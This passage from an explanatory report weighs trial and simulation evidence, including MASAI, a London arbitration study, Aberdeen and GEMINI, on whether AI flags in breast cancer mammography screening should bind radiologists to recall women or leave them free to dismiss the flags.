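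Readers dismissed most of the strongest flags despite the instruction. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the AI labelled 655 women extra high risk and that readers recalled 38.9% of them. Either about 400 of these flags were obviously false, or readers treated the default as strong advice.

The flags were nevertheless informative. In the trial's first report, readers recalled 189 of the 490 women in the extra-high-risk group, and 136 of those recalled had cancer. The extra-high-risk group made up 1.2% of the women in the AI group but had more than half of the screen-detected cancers. If the service had recalled all 490, at least 28% would have had cancer, compared with 25% of women recalled after ordinary double reading.

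That comparison overstates the benefit of a strict binding-flag rule, because it includes 136 cancers that readers recalled anyway. Over the whole trial, recalling the other 400 women would have raised the recall rate from 2.1% to about 2.8%. For the rule to cause no more than 20 false recalls per cancer found, at least 19 or 20 of the 400 would need to have had a cancer that further tests could find. If all of those cancers were ones that later appeared as interval cancers, they would make up about a quarter of the interval cancers in the AI group.

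Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the main results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading.

| | With AI | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
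| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Recall rate | 2.1% | 1.9% |
| False-positive rate | 1.5% | 1.4% |

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The result still met the trial's main aim of ruling out an increase of more than 20%. The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant. AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers with only seven more false positives.

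Sensitivity rose mainly because screening with AI found 76 more cancers. The difference in interval cancers, which appear between screens, was smaller, with Lund University counting 82 with AI and 93 without it. Many of the 76 extra cancers would presumably have been found at a later screen, and a few might never have caused trouble. Finding them earlier may still help, since most of the extra invasive cancers were small and had not reached the lymph nodes. AI also did not increase the detection of low-grade ductal carcinoma in situ, the kind most likely to be harmless.

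The increase in detection was 20% in the first report and 29% over the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may have got used to the AI and come to trust it more. If growing trust had made them follow the default, they should have recalled a larger share of the extra-high-risk women as the trial went on, but that share was 38.6% in the first report and 38.9% at the end.

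### Correct flags that arbitrators overruled

The best evidence on dismissed flags comes from old mammograms, because researchers can look up who later developed cancer. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening including arbitration* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) used examinations of 45,602 women from two London centres, with 39 months of follow-up records. It compared the two original readers with a pair made up of the first reader and Google's AI. Twenty-two experienced readers, working in pairs, then arbitrated 8,732 cases under each centre's usual rules.

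The AI's advantage was largest for cancers that the original screen had missed, and most of it disappeared at arbitration.

| Share flagged or recalled | Two readers, before arbitration | Two readers, after | Reader and AI, before | Reader and AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Cancers found at the next screen | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |

The arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer. Of these cancers, 13 had been found at the original screen, 28 appeared between screens and 52 were found at the next screen. But the arbitrators also correctly overruled the AI on 2,307 women without cancer.

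A strict binding-flag rule with this modern system would have meant recalling all these women. That would have caught 93 more cancers, with about 25 false recalls for each extra cancer found. The share of healthy women recalled would have risen from 3.2% to about 8.3%, which probably no European programme would accept. The false recalls per extra cancer would still be far fewer than the 300 to 1,000 estimated earlier for binding prompts from older CAD.

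The true number of false recalls for each cancer found is probably higher than 25. Experts had recorded the tumour's position for 84 of the 93 women, and in 36 of those 84 the AI had marked only other places. Further tests on a harmless spot might not have found the tumour. Counting only the other 48 women gives nearly 50 false recalls for each cancer. Some of the cancers found three years later may also have been too small to diagnose at the time.

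Arbitrators had understandable reasons for their mistakes. About 93% of the cases they reviewed were normal. Three-quarters of the 93 women had earlier mammograms, which the AI did not analyse, and a reader who sees no change since the last screen has good reason not to recall a woman. The AI had also put more false marks on these women's images than on those of other women with cancer. In a survey afterwards, 15 of 21 readers said they only "somewhat trusted" the AI, and 12 thought it flagged calcifications too often.

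The arbitrators also dismissed about six in ten of the interval cancers that at least one of the two original human readers had flagged, compared with about seven in ten when the AI was the second reader. So a rule that protected only the AI's flags would still let arbitrators dismiss many correct human suspicions.

Warren and colleagues suggest that the AI should use earlier mammograms and show how confident it is in each mark. They also mention sending cases straight to recall when the AI is very confident. That would be a strict binding-flag rule for a small group of cases, and its value would depend on how many of the 93 cancers had very high scores.

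### Simulations of stricter rules

Most studies of AI reading pathways have simulated the arbitrators instead of using real ones. For example, *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms* modelled three ways of using AI in Danish screening. When the AI's result differed from a reader's on a case that had never gone to arbitration, the researchers assumed an arbitrator would be as accurate as the original arbitrators had been.

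This assumption may overstate the AI's benefit. The original arbitrators were settling disagreements between people, and the London and ScreenTrustCAD results suggest that panels are more sceptical of a computer's flag. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* estimated by simulation that replacing the second reader with Google's system would increase cancer detection by 17.7%. When Warren's team tested the same version of the system with real arbitrators, detection rose only from 7.6 to 7.8 per 1,000, a difference that could be due to chance. The two studies used different groups of women, but arbitrators dismissing the AI's flags probably accounts for much of the gap.

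Frazer, Peña-Solorzano and colleagues (2024) accounted for the AI's influence on readers in *Comparison of AI-integrated pathways with human-AI interaction*. They note that AI compares well with individual radiologists but cannot match the multi-reader systems that Australia, Sweden and the UK use. This is an argument against strict binding flags in double reading, where the AI would overrule a team rather than one person.

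The number of false alarms a binding flag causes also depends heavily on where a service sets the threshold. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) describes a study by Chen and colleagues in which AI sorted examinations into risk groups, with 3,625 false positives in the "elevated" group and 7,365 in the "intermediate" group. The researchers warned that recall rates would rise markedly if radiologists felt compelled to recall everyone at intermediate risk.

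In Aberdeen, de Vries and colleagues simulated a stricter threshold for the AI's extra flags, which would have increased recalls by 9.3% instead of 11.3% but missed one of the 11 extra cancers. They also modelled combinations in which the AI replaced the second reader when both the AI and the first reader judged a mammogram normal. Their main combination would have found the same 11 extra cancers with no rise in recalls and up to 31% less reading.

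Eisemann and colleagues simulated a binding all-clear, the opposite of a binding flag. Women whose examinations the AI tagged "normal" would return to routine screening, and no radiologist could recall them. In the AI group, this would have prevented 1,905 recalls but missed the 20 cancers that radiologists found among those women, so about 94 healthy women would have avoided a recall for each cancer missed. A service might find that ratio attractive, but the policy would abandon the principle behind the no-downgrade rule, because a reader's suspicion could not lead to a recall once the AI had cleared the woman.

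### Rule, algorithm and staffing

MASAI changed several things at once, so its better results do not show whether the default of recall helped. Readers saw the AI's scores and marks, one radiologist instead of two read most examinations, and readers were told to recall the top 1% by default. In the first report, readers found 41 more cancers in the AI group than in the control group, and they found 136 cancers in the extra-high-risk group, so the instruction could in principle explain all of the gain or none of it.

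The change in staffing is unlikely to explain the extra cancers found. Lång and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, so moving most women to single reading should have reduced detection. It rose by 1.4 per 1,000 instead. Single reading also tends to produce fewer false positives, which may have offset some extra false alarms caused by the AI.

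Updating the software can also change which cancers a fixed rule covers. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* compared the software version used in MASAI with a newer one. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers, up from 87.1%, but the share of interval cancers with that score stayed at about 45%. A binding rule based on the top score would therefore cover more of the cancers that readers already find, but about the same share of those they miss.

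GEMINI comes closer to isolating the effect of a flag and its compulsory review, because the AI's results stayed hidden until the normal process was complete. The readers knew the AI would check their work, which could have made them less careful, but there is no sign that it did. They found 9.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 8.0 in an earlier study at the same site, though pandemic delays to screening may have contributed to the rise.

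None of these studies varied only readers' freedom to dismiss the AI's flags while keeping the AI and staffing the same. PRAIM's alerts would suit such a trial. When a radiologist rejected an alert, the software could randomly let her decision stand or send the case to the consensus conference.

### Local failures and responsibility

Letting readers dismiss flags also protects women when the AI does not perform as the service expected. At 12 NHS sites, Google's system needed a new threshold because the mammograms differed from those researchers had used to set the old one. MedImaging reports that the system initially exceeded the target recall rate and kept recalling more women even after the adjustment. The AI was running in the background, so nobody came to harm.

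In Aberdeen, the AI flagged 14.6% of women, up from 13.0% in the earlier study. De Vries and colleagues think a software update on the mammography machine may have caused the increase. Under a strict binding-flag rule, an increase of that size could add as many as 16 recalls per 1,000 women to the service's usual 45 per 1,000. With compulsory review, the main effect is more work for the reviewers.

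Arbitration can take considerable time. In the London study, arbitrations rose from 891 to 2,158 at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements, and by 22% at the centre that already arbitrated every recall. Even so, Warren and colleagues estimated that replacing the second reader would save 36–44% of total reading time.

Lång and colleagues also favor leaving the final decision to radiologists because this fits established medical and legal requirements, while the legal position of an AI that decides alone is uncertain. Under a strict binding-flag rule, a radiologist who disagreed with a flag would have to sign a recall she thought unnecessary. Compulsory review avoids this by moving the power to dismiss a flag from one person to others who can explain their decision.

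So far, policy has moved more clearly towards AI support than towards binding flags. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, written by an expert panel, states that MASAI's results confirm a role for AI-supported reading in future mammography screening. The European Commission's guidelines also suggest adding AI to double reading. Denmark's Capital Region already uses AI routinely, and the UK's EDITH trial will compare several AI tools at 30 sites.
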